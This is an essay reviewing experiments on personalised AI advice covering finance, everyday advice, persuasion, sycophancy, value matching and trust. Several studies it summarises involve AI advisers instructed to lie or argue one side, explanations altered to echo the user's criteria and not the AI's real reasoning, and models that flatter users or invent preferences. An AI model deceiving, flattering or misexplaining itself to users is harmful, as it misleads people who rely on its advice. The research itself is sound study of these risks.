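Economic theory provides a standard for how household financial advice should vary with a person's circumstances. Choukhmane and colleagues use a simulation to test whether AI advice meets that standard.

Each simulated person starts at 22 with no savings. Every year the program picks a request for advice written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replaces only the figures with the simulated person's. For example, one respondent wrote about being 23 and making $30,000 a year, and the program changed this to 22 and $29,480. GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer, and a second model converted the answer into amounts: $22,847 to spend, $1,000 to put somewhere safe and $5,633 to invest in diversified stock funds. The program then drew the year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, updated the person's finances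 and repeated the process.

The researchers compared the outcome with the best plan under a standard model, in which people want the highest expected value of

sum over all years t of δᵗ × Cₜ^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here Cₜ is spending in year t, δ is the discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's, and γ measures how much they dislike risk. Choukhmane and colleagues also looked for the δ and γ that would bring the AI's advice as close as possible to the best plan. For GPT-5.2, these were 1.044 and 5.2. That γ is ordinary, but a δ above 1 implies someone who gives more weight to next year's satisfaction than to this year's, so the model's advice was to save more than most people would probably want to.

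The quality of the advice depends heavily on what the adviser knows about the user. Respondents described their finances in 43 words on average, and only 34 per cent mentioned a dollar amount. The researchers therefore wrote a fuller request that listed the person's age, income, balances and employment, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and asked for advice of a professional standard. With this request, δ fell to 0.99, a much more plausible value. The share of recommended savings rates that were multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests the use of rules of thumb, fell from about 31 per cent under the ordinary requests to about 15 per cent. The ordinary requests had also led to excessive spending cuts of about 50 per cent after a job loss. With the fuller request, the cuts were smaller and spending recovered faster.

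The extra facts may not explain all of the improvement, because the fuller request also mentioned planning theory and a professional's duties. Even with the fuller request, the model failed to rebalance portfolios. The standard is also limited because it assumes that everyone has the same preferences. Someone who wants to leave money to their children may reasonably save more than the theory recommends, though almost nobody in the survey mentioned this wish.

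### When the adviser misunderstands the client

In the simulation, the researchers could give the model the facts, but a real adviser has to get them from a client who may not know which ones matter. For *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in a laboratory with 64 participants and analysed data from 60 of them.

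Each participant played an investor described in a short story, so the researchers knew what the investor wanted. One investor sought growth and liked health-care companies, another was cautious and wanted regular dividends, and the third was a risk-taker looking for undervalued companies. Each investor had three preferences, which the story implied but did not list. The adviser, which ran on a small Llama model, asked questions until it judged that it had enough information. The participant then discussed four stocks with it, one at a time, and ranked them.

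A human financial expert who conducted the same interviews identified 85 per cent of the preferences. The AI identified 70 per cent, where guessing would have given 50. The AI matched the expert on the growth investor, at 78 per cent, and came close on the cautious one, at 82 per cent against the expert's 89. On the risk-taker, the AI identified only 53 per cent, against the expert's 89. The comparison is rough because the expert interviewed only three participants for each investor.

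Some failures arose because participants confused growth stocks with value stocks or didn't know which industries rise and fall with the economy. The model also invented preferences, especially when participants were unsure or contradicted themselves.

To score the final decisions, the researchers compared each participant's ranking with one based on an expert's judgment of how well each stock suited the investor. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for four stocks without ties is

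ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10

The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and 0.8 when they differ only by a swap of two neighbouring stocks. The table shows the average correlation for all participants, and then by whether the adviser had correctly identified more than half of the investor's preferences.

| Adviser | All participants | Preferences understood | Preferences misunderstood |
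|---|---|---|---|
| Not tailored | 0.11 | – | – |
| Tailored | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Tailored, extroverted personality | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Tailored, conscientious personality | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Compared with an adviser that knew nothing about the client, the tailored adviser produced a much better ranking when it understood the client and a worse one when it misunderstood. The averages in the second row imply that it understood about three-quarters of its clients. If these averages stayed the same at other success rates, tailoring would improve decisions only if the adviser understood at least 48 per cent of its clients.

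That calculation is only illustrative, because the researchers could not randomly assign which participants the adviser understood. Participants who described their investor clearly may also have been better at ranking stocks. The improvement over the untailored adviser was statistically significant only for clients whom the adviser had understood.

Participants hardly noticed the tailoring. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the adviser understood their needs was 5.72 with tailoring and 5.76 without. Takayanagi and colleagues also measured emotional trust by asking whether participants felt content to rely on the adviser for their decisions. The average was 5.24 with tailoring and 5.10 without, which was not a significant difference. Here tailoring seems to have improved some people's decisions without making the advice feel more personal, which is the opposite of what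 its critics fear. But people who can't tell whether an adviser is tailored to them probably wouldn't notice if it misunderstood them either.

### Why participants preferred the worse adviser

A separate group of participants compared the two advisers with personalities. Both used the client's preferences, but the researchers instructed one to be extroverted and the other to be conscientious. Participants ranked the stocks less accurately with the extroverted adviser, yet they were more willing to use it again (5.46 against 4.89). Among those whose preferences both advisers had understood, emotional trust was also higher for the extroverted one (5.24 against 4.71). They rated the two advisers' knowledge of the stocks equally, at 6.

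The advisers' language may explain both results. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones. It emphasised a stock's attractions and left out serious drawbacks, whereas the conscientious adviser gave a more balanced account. Seven of the 31 participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. Leaving out the drawbacks could have made the conversations more pleasant and the rankings less accurate.

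The finding is only suggestive. Takayanagi and colleagues don't report a significance test for the difference in ranking accuracy between the two personalities, and the result for emotional trust is one of 28 comparisons of ratings. Their instructions also changed several traits at once. The extroverted adviser was supposed to be low in conscientiousness, which alone could have made it careless about risks.

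### A trial of everyday advice

Participants in the financial study made decisions for invented investors, but *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied people with problems of their own. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In July 2025 the team recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults, for a 20-minute conversation with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

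Every participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of nine groups. Eight of the groups discussed their chosen area with a chatbot whose instructions varied in three ways, giving 2 × 2 × 2 combinations:

- The instructions either put strong emphasis on safety, drawing on methods from psychological therapy, or said little about it.
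- They asked for either specific, concrete advice or general advice.
- They either included the participant's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem, or left all of these out.

The ninth group, the control, talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

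In the eight advice groups, 75.6 per cent said that they had, as did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. Tailoring raised the figure by about four percentage points, from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 8 points. Neither of the other two instructions had a detectable effect. The tailored chatbot did not give more advice per message, so the amount of advice doesn't explain the difference.

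Luettgau and colleagues think the personal facts probably let the model give more feasible and useful advice. That is plausible, but the facts could also have just made the advice sound relevant. Nobody scored how well the advice fitted each person, so the trial can't show whether tailoring made the advice better or only more convincing. The trial also relied on people's own reports of what they had done, which may be inaccurate or reflect what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This probably inflated the overall rates more than the difference between the tailored and untailored groups.

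The advice was rarely dangerous. A separate model checked every message and replaced any that it judged harmful before the participant saw it. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and found that 0.09 per cent of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, or about 1 per cent, would have received at least one. The instructions that emphasised safety did not reduce the rate. The rate leaves out any harmful messages that the filter missed, and the professionals who rated examples to train the filter often disagreed about what counted as harmful. The rate is also a poor measure of less obvious failures, such as harmless advice that did not suit the person.

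Participants did not seem more careful when more was at stake. Over 60 per cent followed advice that a model had classified as high-stakes, such as advice with lasting consequences. People who described their problem as very severe followed the advice least often, but 62 per cent of them still did. These are correlations, because the researchers could not assign people serious problems.

Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over chatting about hobbies. The researchers measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires on mood, health, sleep and social life into one score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored lower than the hobby group, perhaps because they had been thinking about their problems, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. At that point, the tailored groups scored slightly higher than the untailored ones, by 0.05, but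 no higher than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that tailoring offset some of the drop in well-being from discussing a problem but did not make people better off.

This weakens the case for tailoring but doesn't refute it. Good advice can have benefits that a well-being questionnaire would miss three weeks later, such as a better job application or an earlier visit to a doctor. Still, if the tailored advice was better, it made little difference to how people felt.

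### The same arguments in familiar terms

The tailored chatbot in the trial could change both its advice and its wording. Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone by keeping the arguments the same. They asked 407 people in the UK to read about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money to cover the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they approved this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

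Participants then questioned an assistant that ran on GPT-5.4. It always used the same prepared arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For half of the participants, it said it would explain things in terms of their work, studies or hobbies, and added suitable analogies. Within each of these two groups, it was warm to half of the participants, praising their questions and using emojis. Afterwards, participants rated their confidence and decided on the budget again.

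| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Initial supporters of the budget who then rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and neutral | 11.5 | 60.3% |
| Familiar terms, neutral | 4.4 | 54.2% |
| Plain, warm | 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Familiar terms, warm | 8.2 | 56.4% |

The plain, neutral assistant persuaded people most. Adding either familiar terms or warmth made it significantly less persuasive. Adding both restored most of the lost persuasiveness, leaving no significant difference from the plain version. Averaged over the neutral and warm assistants, familiar terms made no significant difference. The experiment therefore does not support the fear that familiar terms make weak arguments more convincing, but they made only the neutral assistant less persuasive.

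Participants noticed the tailoring: they rated their agreement that the assistant had used their background at 5.63 on a seven-point scale when it had, against 3.87 when it had not. In the financial study, by contrast, the personal facts changed the advice but participants did not notice. Tailoring did not produce a detectable rise in trust in either experiment.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations for the weaker effect of familiar terms, none of which they tested. The references to participants' backgrounds added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. People may also have seen an explicit mention of their job as a persuasive tactic. The effect of familiar terms alone was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for answer length. However, using familiar terms made the answers longer, so the effects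 of terms and length are hard to separate.

Familiar terms and warmth had no detectable effect on reliance. Of the participants who first approved the budget, 57 per cent rejected it after talking to the assistant, while only 9.5 per cent moved the other way. The rejection rate varied little between versions of the assistant, though a yes-or-no choice may be too coarse to detect a shift of a few points in confidence. Every participant talked to an assistant that gave only one side and ended by inviting them to reconsider, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds without it. It also can't show whether those who switched relied on the assistant too much, because the invented city had no correct budget.

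### What larger persuasion studies found

Yazan and colleagues summarise conflicting results from experiments on political persuasion. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues with 77,000 participants, personalised messages were no more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4, when given personal information about people, persuaded them more successfully than human opponents did. In three experiments by Lin and colleagues, an analysis after the fact identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but their fourth experiment, which included a group without personalisation, found no significant difference. Costello and colleagues reduced belief in conspiracy theories through conversations with an AI, but they personalised every conversation about a participant's belief, so the effect of personalisation can't be separated from that of the arguments.

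The results conflict less once we consider what each study compared. When a study compares a personalised AI with a person, the AI has extra information as well as being a machine, so any difference could come from either. The clearest test is to compare the same AI with and without the personal facts. The study with 77,000 people and the fourth experiment by Lin and colleagues both did this and found no benefit from adding the facts. The UK trial made the same kind of comparison and found an effect of only four percentage points, on a different outcome.

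The studies also personalised in different ways. Some gave the model people's age, sex and education, while others gave it their initial opinions. Answering an objection someone has just raised makes for a better reply, whereas mentioning their age may add nothing to the argument. The chatbot that Ross and colleagues used to correct financial misconceptions responded to each participant's own explanation. Two smaller studies that Yazan and colleagues cite fit this distinction. In one, explanations that used people's own criteria for a decision raised agreement with an AI's advice in two of three tasks. In the other, people relied less on a chatbot that imitated their community's way of speaking.

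These studies of political persuasion are an imperfect guide to how people respond to advice. Participants usually already have an opinion, which the AI tries to change. A person who asks a chatbot about a pension often has no opinion yet and wants a recommendation to follow.

### Whether knowing the user makes a model less independent

Knowing personal facts about a user could also make an adviser worse by making it more reluctant to disagree. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested this in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, using nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They distinguish how a model treats a user's feelings from whether it adopts the user's beliefs, and they think personal facts should ideally affect only how it treats the user's feelings.

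Each model answered the same prompts with and without a short description of an invented user, which covered age, sex, education, work, intelligence and personality. The traits were chosen at random, so most were irrelevant to the question. GPT-4o-mini compared the two answers on each measure. If the description made no difference, answers written with it should have come out ahead in half the comparisons.

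The effect depended on what the user was asking for. With 250 requests for personal advice, the description made models validate users' feelings and hedge more often. But the models accepted the user's account of the problem less often, because they used the person's traits to suggest a different diagnosis. With 250 quarrels in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking, the description again increased validation and hedging, but it did not change how much the models blamed that person. In debates, it made them more open to the user's position. On factual exam questions, it did not consistently make them more sycophantic, and their sycophancy there depended on whether the user challenged the answer.

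These results do not support a general claim that a model becomes more sycophantic once it knows the user. Nor do they show that personal facts improve advice on private problems, because a model can disagree with the user and be wrong. Suppose a woman asks how to persuade her manager to reduce her workload, and the model has a note that she is anxious. If it replies that her anxiety is the real problem, it challenges her account but may overlook an unreasonable manager.

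Kelley and Riedl also tested longer arguments, in which one copy of the Qwen3 model defended a position for ten rounds against another copy that played the user. The defending copy abandoned its position significantly more often when the simulated user drew on invented personal experiences than when the objections were generic. This could be a weakness that matters when users push for validation. But the personal objections also contained different arguments from the generic ones, so the defending copy may have been giving in or taking account of new information. The experiment also used only one model and no real users.

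A commercial chatbot with memory may know far more about a user than any of these descriptions contained. Luettgau and colleagues supplied their model with answers only once, for a single conversation, and they suggest that the effect on advice-following could be larger when a chatbot draws on tens or hundreds of earlier conversations. More history can make advice fit better, but it can also preserve mistakes. In the financial study, a misunderstood preference affected the discussion of four stocks, but a chatbot that stored the same mistake could repeat it for months. A chatbot with memory can also treat a user's opinions as facts about her circumstances. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister once called the sister selfish, a chatbot may store that as a fact and use it the next time the woman asks for advice. The advice would then look tailored to her situation while repeating her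 own view of it, and she could correct the stored claim only if she could see it.

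## Advisers that share the user's opinions, values or personality

A chatbot that adopts a user's view that her sister is selfish is matching the user rather than tailoring its advice to her circumstances. Developers can match an adviser to its user deliberately, but matching can also arise unintentionally, through stored conversations or training on human approval. Whether it gives the user a good reason for trust depends on what the two share. An opinion such as "index funds lose money half the time" contains a factual claim that may be wrong, whereas a value such as "I care more about security than about getting rich" does not. A shared personality has no direct bearing on the advice.

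### Why similarity breeds trust

People tend to like others who resemble them, which psychologists call the similarity-attraction effect. In a 1961 experiment, Donn Byrne showed students a questionnaire that a stranger had supposedly filled in. Students whose own answers agreed with the stranger's liked the stranger more and judged them more intelligent, better informed and more moral. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reviews later work that links the effect to feeling understood and validated. It also cites signs that the effect extends to machines. For example, Mehrotra and colleagues found in 2021 that people trusted a software agent more when its values were closer to their own.

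An adviser that shares the user's principles is likely to pass Mayer and colleagues' test of integrity, so shared values are a sound reason for that kind of trust. They matter most when the user can't watch what the adviser does, because an adviser with the same aims needs less watching. But shared values are not evidence that the adviser has its facts right.

The woman choosing between her mortgage and an index fund shows where each belongs. Suppose the fund has a 75 per cent chance of leaving her $20,000 better off than paying down the mortgage would, and a 25 per cent chance of leaving her $20,000 worse off. Let k be how many times more a loss matters to her than a gain of the same size. The fund is then the better choice if

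0.75 > 0.25 × k

which holds when k is below 3. Someone with a k of 2 should buy the fund and someone with a k of 4 should pay down the mortgage, and neither is making a mistake. An adviser that uses the woman's own k therefore gives her better advice. The 75 per cent, however, is an estimate about funds and doesn't depend on who is asking. If the adviser also adopts her belief that the fund loses half the time, the condition becomes 0.5 > 0.5 × k, and the adviser will wrongly send her to the mortgage even if her k is 2.

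### Matching opinions and personality

Eder and colleagues tested opinions and personality in the same experiment. They recruited 1,000 people, broadly representative of the UK, and measured how extroverted each one was. They gave each person one of five topics, such as higher taxes on the rich or the use of animals in research, and four statements about it to rate. The participants then discussed the topic with a chatbot for three to five minutes, rated the chatbot on five-point scales and rated the four statements again.

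The chatbot ran on GPT-5. System prompts made it extroverted or introverted and had it argue for or against the proposal. The researchers assigned the four combinations at random, so chance determined whether a chatbot matched its user. The prompts worked as intended. A second model read 50 simulated conversations and correctly identified the chatbot's side in all of them and its personality in 47.

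The table gives the change in each rating for one point of difference between participants. Both opinion and extroversion ran from −2 to 2.

| Rating | Chatbot in favour, per point of the user's support | Chatbot against, per point of the user's opposition | Introverted chatbot, per point of the user's introversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.29 | +0.24 | −0.19 |
| Competence | +0.23 | +0.20 | −0.18 |
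| Persuasiveness | +0.27 | +0.25 | no significant change |
| Satisfaction | +0.22 | +0.14 | −0.24 |

Warmth ratings also rose when opinions matched, by 0.26 per point. These effects are consistent but modest. Someone who leaned one point in favour of a proposal trusted the chatbot that supported it about 0.6 points more than someone who leaned one point against. The opinions of user and chatbot together explained no more than 5 per cent of the variation in any rating in the table.

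The personality results contradict similarity-attraction theory, which predicts that people prefer those who resemble them. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted chatbot about equally, but introverts rated the introverted one lower than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that an introverted user and an introverted chatbot may struggle to keep a conversation going, or that people have grown used to outgoing chatbots. In the financial study by Takayanagi and colleagues, participants were also more willing to return to an extroverted adviser, whatever their own personality. Eder and colleagues tested only extroversion, so a match on some other trait might matter more.

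As in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, there was no neutral chatbot, so disagreement may account for some of the gap in trust. The matching chatbot also validated the user, responding to the user's points in a sample conversation with "Exactly!" and "I'm with you!", so the effect of shared opinions is hard to separate from the effects of sycophancy.

### Whether agreement is evidence of competence

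All the chatbots ran on the same model, yet participants judged the one that agreed with them more competent. In ordinary life, it can be reasonable to treat agreement as a sign of competence. Suppose a user is 80 per cent sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question. Her adviser is equally likely to be a good one, right 90 per cent of the time, or a useless one, right half the time. If the adviser's errors are independent of hers, a good adviser will agree with her in 74 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a useless one in 50 per cent. Agreement therefore raises the chance that she has a good adviser from 50 per cent to about 60 per cent (0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5)).

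The calculation works only if the adviser reached its view independently. An adviser that a developer has matched to the user will agree with her whether or not its advice is good, so the chance stays at 50 per cent. She would be wrong to draw the same conclusion from a matched chatbot's agreement that she could rightly draw from a stranger's, but the two look alike in conversation.

People also seemed to misjudge which chatbot had influenced them more. They rated the chatbot that agreed with them as more persuasive, but changed their opinions more after talking to the one that disagreed. In the researchers' regression, someone who opposed a proposal by one point moved about 0.38 points towards the view of a chatbot that supported it, while someone who supported it by one point didn't move. When the chatbot argued against the proposal, the supporter moved about 0.32 points towards its view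 and the opponent about 0.11.

Eder and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be unusually effective when they disagree with people, and that people struggle to notice an AI's influence. But part of the pattern may be statistical. When people answer the same questions twice, those who gave extreme answers the first time tend to give more moderate ones the second time. This shift moves opponents towards the chatbot's position and supporters away from it, so it could produce the asymmetry even if the chatbot influenced both groups equally. A comparison group that answered twice without a persuasive conversation in between would have shown how much of the asymmetry this shift explains.

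### The right decision for the wrong reasons

An adviser can recommend the option a user's values favour but justify it with values she doesn't hold. It can also use her values to argue for the opposite option. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) built advisers that differed in these ways and asked which ones people would use.

Park and colleagues first had 121 participants from the US and UK complete a 21-item questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The theory treats concern for other people as opposed to personal success and power, and independence and novelty as opposed to security, conformity and tradition. The researchers chose eight everyday dilemmas, each involving a conflict between two opposing values. For each dilemma, a language model wrote four short replies, one for every combination of the two options and the two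 values used to argue for them. The participant's questionnaire scores then determined which adviser gave which reply.

In one dilemma, the user's best friend Maya has a thirtieth birthday party just before an important presentation at work. A participant who scored higher on loyalty to friends than on achievement saw advice along these lines:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reasons | Go to the party | Maya has always supported you, and she needs you there |
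| Matches the decision only | Go to the party | Managing both commitments shows discipline and builds your reputation |
| Matches the reasons only | Stay home and prepare | You would arrive too exhausted to be good company, so see her when you can give her real attention |

After each dilemma, participants picked the adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. They chose the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision 40 per cent of the time, the one that shared both 31 per cent, and the one that shared only their decision 29 per cent. The first adviser's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may seek advice to consider alternatives, and may welcome a contrary recommendation if it appeals to something they care about.

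The study's design makes that reading less certain. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so participants who liked that option had to divide their choices between them. The contrary adviser may have been chosen most often partly because no other adviser recommended its option. When choices are grouped by recommendation instead of by adviser, 60 per cent went to an adviser that recommended what the participant's values favoured.

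The researchers also inferred from the questionnaire which decision a participant's values favoured, rather than asking what the participant would do. Of the 95 participants who explained their overall favourite adviser, 31 said that it matched their own thinking. Ten of those 31 had picked the adviser designed to recommend against their values, so that adviser may have agreed with them.

The contrary adviser's lead also varied with the values involved, and was larger in dilemmas that set self-interest against concern for others than in the rest. About 88 per cent of participants put concern for others first, so in these dilemmas the contrary adviser usually recommended the self-interested option for unselfish reasons. For example, it might suggest taking a well-paid job at a questionable company in order to improve it from inside. Some participants may have wanted a fresh perspective, and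 others a respectable reason to do what suited them.

### From asking an adviser to letting it act

In the last part of the experiment, participants considered new tasks without seeing what any adviser would say. For six situations, including apologising to a friend, donating to charity and choosing job applicants, they said which adviser they would consult and which they would let act for them. For five messages from friends, they chose between writing a reply themselves and letting an adviser draft one. They could now refuse all three advisers.

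In the new tasks, the gap in preference between the fully matched adviser and the one that matched only the reasons shifted by 12.9 percentage points in favour of the fully matched one. This erased the earlier preference for the adviser that matched only the reasons, but no adviser had a statistically significant lead. People may care more about an adviser's decisions when it will carry them out. But the tasks, the information and the option to refuse also changed, and Park and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the shift to the adviser's greater autonomy.

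Refusals give clearer evidence about autonomy. Participants turned down every adviser in 12 per cent of choices about consulting, 27 per cent about drafting and 38 per cent about acting. Consulting and acting involved the same six situations, so the 26-point difference between them probably reflects the role. Matching participants' values and decisions did not remove this reluctance.

People with a strong preference for one value over its opposite were also more likely to refuse every adviser. The third of participants with the strongest preferences did so in 17 per cent of consulting choices and 41 per cent of drafting choices, compared with 5 and 16 per cent for the third with the weakest preferences. This analysis was exploratory, but it counts against the expectation that value matching will win over people with firm values. All the choices were hypothetical, and no adviser drafted or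 sent anything.

### Explanations fitted to the user's criteria

Unlike Park and colleagues, who changed both the recommendation and the reasons, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tailored only the explanation to the user. Their 167 participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want a second date.

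Participants first made decisions without any AI, which let the researchers estimate how much weight each person gave to each factor. In the main phase they made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation that highlighted certain factors, and then decided again. The weights behind the explanation were a mixture:

weights shown = α × user's weights + (1 − α) × AI's weights

At α = 0 the explanation reflected the AI's real criteria, and at α = 1 it reflected the user's. The researchers varied α at random over five levels, with ten decisions at each. If the AI had relied on education but the user thought age mattered most, a high α would make the explanation emphasise age, which had little to do with how the AI had reached its prediction.

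In the income and dating tasks, participants agreed with the AI significantly more often once α reached 0.75, and in the dating task agreement had already risen at 0.25. In the reoffending task, agreement did not change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose. Yang and colleagues report that the fitted explanations also made participants more alike in how readily they followed the AI, so differences between people offered less protection.

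The income result is the most troubling for users, because the question has a correct answer and the explanation matched to the user's criteria added no evidence about it. Users can't tell whether the AI is right from an explanation that only repeats their own criteria. Participants' decisions about reoffending stayed stable, which is more reassuring. They may have taken more care because a defendant's future was at stake, but we can't conclude that from three tasks that differ in many other ways.

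Once participants learned about the adjustment, which made the explanations more pleasing but left the predictions unchanged, 71.8 per cent objected to it in the high-stakes task. They were more tolerant in the dating task but still expected disclosure.

### The argument over value-matched advisers

The best reason to match an adviser's values to the user's is that many recommendations depend on somebody's values. To advise on Maya's party, a chatbot has to weigh friendship against work. If it doesn't use the user's priorities, it will use those it acquired in training. Eder and colleagues cite evidence that language models lean towards dominant Western values. A chatbot that gave everyone the same advice would then judge every life by one group's standards. Matching also helps meet the alignment condition that Manzini and colleagues set for justified trust.

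This is a good argument for using a person's values to weigh outcomes, as with k in the mortgage example, but not for adopting her beliefs about what those outcomes will be. People rarely state the two separately, however. When the man with the blood-pressure tablets says he doesn't trust doctors, he may be expressing a value, such as wanting to make his own decisions, or a belief that doctors prescribe drugs that don't work. If a chatbot treats the belief as a value, it will confirm his error in order to respect his autonomy. Eder and colleagues warn that opinion matching across a whole society could leave groups of people with different versions of reality.

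Reading someone's values correctly doesn't settle what to recommend, either. Park and colleagues obtained a plausible argument from each value for each option in all eight dilemmas. In an advance check of the replies, readers who didn't know the intended answers identified the value in 94 per cent of judgments and the recommendation in 98 per cent. The man could hear that stopping his tablets would free him from doctors, or that taking them could prevent a stroke that would leave him dependent on other people. Both arguments appeal to independence. If he trusts whichever one he hears because it reflects his values, the adviser could steer him towards either choice.

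One possible safeguard against this weakness is for the adviser to argue for its recommendation from the user's values and then give the strongest case for the alternative from the same values. The user would see that her values leave the question open and that the answer depends on facts, such as how likely a stroke is. People chose the contrary adviser 40 per cent of the time, which suggests that many would tolerate this, although nobody has tested whether it would improve their decisions. Eder and colleagues add that services could disclose when they adapt to a user's views, let her control how much they adapt and offer a version that doesn't. With disclosure, she would at least know not to count the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion.

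### What preferred answers leave out

Park and colleagues say they did their study partly because training on people's preferences, as in RLHF, doesn't necessarily capture the values behind those preferences. Two raters can prefer the same answer because of different values, so their choices don't reveal what either cares about. A model could learn to produce the decisions people favour without learning to reason from their values.

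The choices in the experiment support this concern. When two advisers recommended the same option, participants chose the one that reasoned from their own values 31 per cent of the time and the one that reasoned from the opposing value 29 per cent of the time, a difference that was not significant. Such choices would give a reward model almost no signal for distinguishing the two. Raters can only reward differences in reasoning that they notice, and readers in the preliminary check found these faint, rating pairs of replies with the same recommendation only 3.02 out of 5 for how distinct their reasons were.

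Training would also exaggerate the preference that participants did show. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to choices among three options, with each option's reward equal to the logarithm of its share of choices. If a model started by giving the three kinds of reply equally often, and training used the β of 0.1 from the blood-pressure example, the reply that matched only the user's reasons would rise from a third of answers to about 89 per cent. The model would then nearly always recommend against the user's values, even though participants had chosen replies that recommended in line with their values 60 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has trained a model on this experiment.

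A developer might then use the same model as an agent that sends messages or screens job applicants, tasks for which participants no longer preferred that kind of adviser. Park and colleagues therefore want developers to evaluate decisions separately from reasons in each role: helping someone think, drafting for review, and acting alone. Comparing pairs of answers would also miss the participants who wanted no adviser to act for them, because raters who must pick the better answer can't say that neither system should have the job.

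## Whether people can tell good advice from bad

People can judge advice only by the differences they notice, whether they are rating it for training or deciding which adviser to trust. If they can tell good advice from bad, they will lose trust in an adviser that misleads them and gain trust in one that improves, whatever its manner, so developers will have a commercial reason to make advice accurate. If they can't, they will base their trust on the adviser's manner, which training on human approval can make more pleasing without improving the advice.

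Some of the earlier experiments point to the second possibility. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers from models after RLHF, and Takayanagi and colleagues' participants were more eager to return to the adviser they had been using when they ranked stocks less accurately. But neither experiment tested what people learn from an adviser's record. Someone who uses the same chatbot for months may catch its mistakes and trust it less.

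### Four experiments on an adviser's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of learning. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool. In the first two experiments, participants got 49 per cent right, about the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

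In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Over the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time and an unhelpful one never did. Each adviser agreed with the participant's first answer in two of those four conversations. In the fifth, the test conversation, the adviser always disagreed. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

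The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the test. In the third experiment, some received only a one-line hint that named an answer. In the fourth, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant.

| Experiment and adviser | First answer to the test question | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chatbot | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
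| 2, chatbot | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, chatbot | Sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, chatbot | Sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, hint | Sure and right | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, hint | Sure and right | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, chatbot | Sure, right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, person | Sure, right half the time | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people followed the helpful chatbot much more than the unhelpful one. Without it, the chatbot's record made no significant difference. In the second experiment, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right all four times. In the third, the unhelpful chatbot did slightly better, at 48 per cent against 38, but that gap could easily be chance.

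Feedback did not, however, help participants recognise a wrong answer. In the third experiment, the adviser's answer in the test was always wrong, and participants had on average been 95 per cent confident of the right one. Among those whose chatbot had been helpful, 67 per cent followed it and gave up a correct answer. The group's RSR, the share of right answers kept when the advice is wrong, was therefore 33 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for people whose chatbot had always been wrong. The first group had some reason to defer to the chatbot, because it had just corrected two answers they had been confident about. But a good record is evidence of how reliable an adviser is in general, and it can make a particular mistake harder to reject.

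Participants tended to trust the chatbot from the start. In the fourth experiment, they sided with GPT-5 in 83 per cent of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record. A helpful record did not significantly raise that figure, although an exploratory comparison adjusting for how often the chatbot was right found a rise from 74 to 90 per cent. Feedback seems to work mainly by reducing trust in bad advisers, so people may go on trusting an adviser as much as they did at first if they never discover its mistakes.

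### Chatbots compared with people

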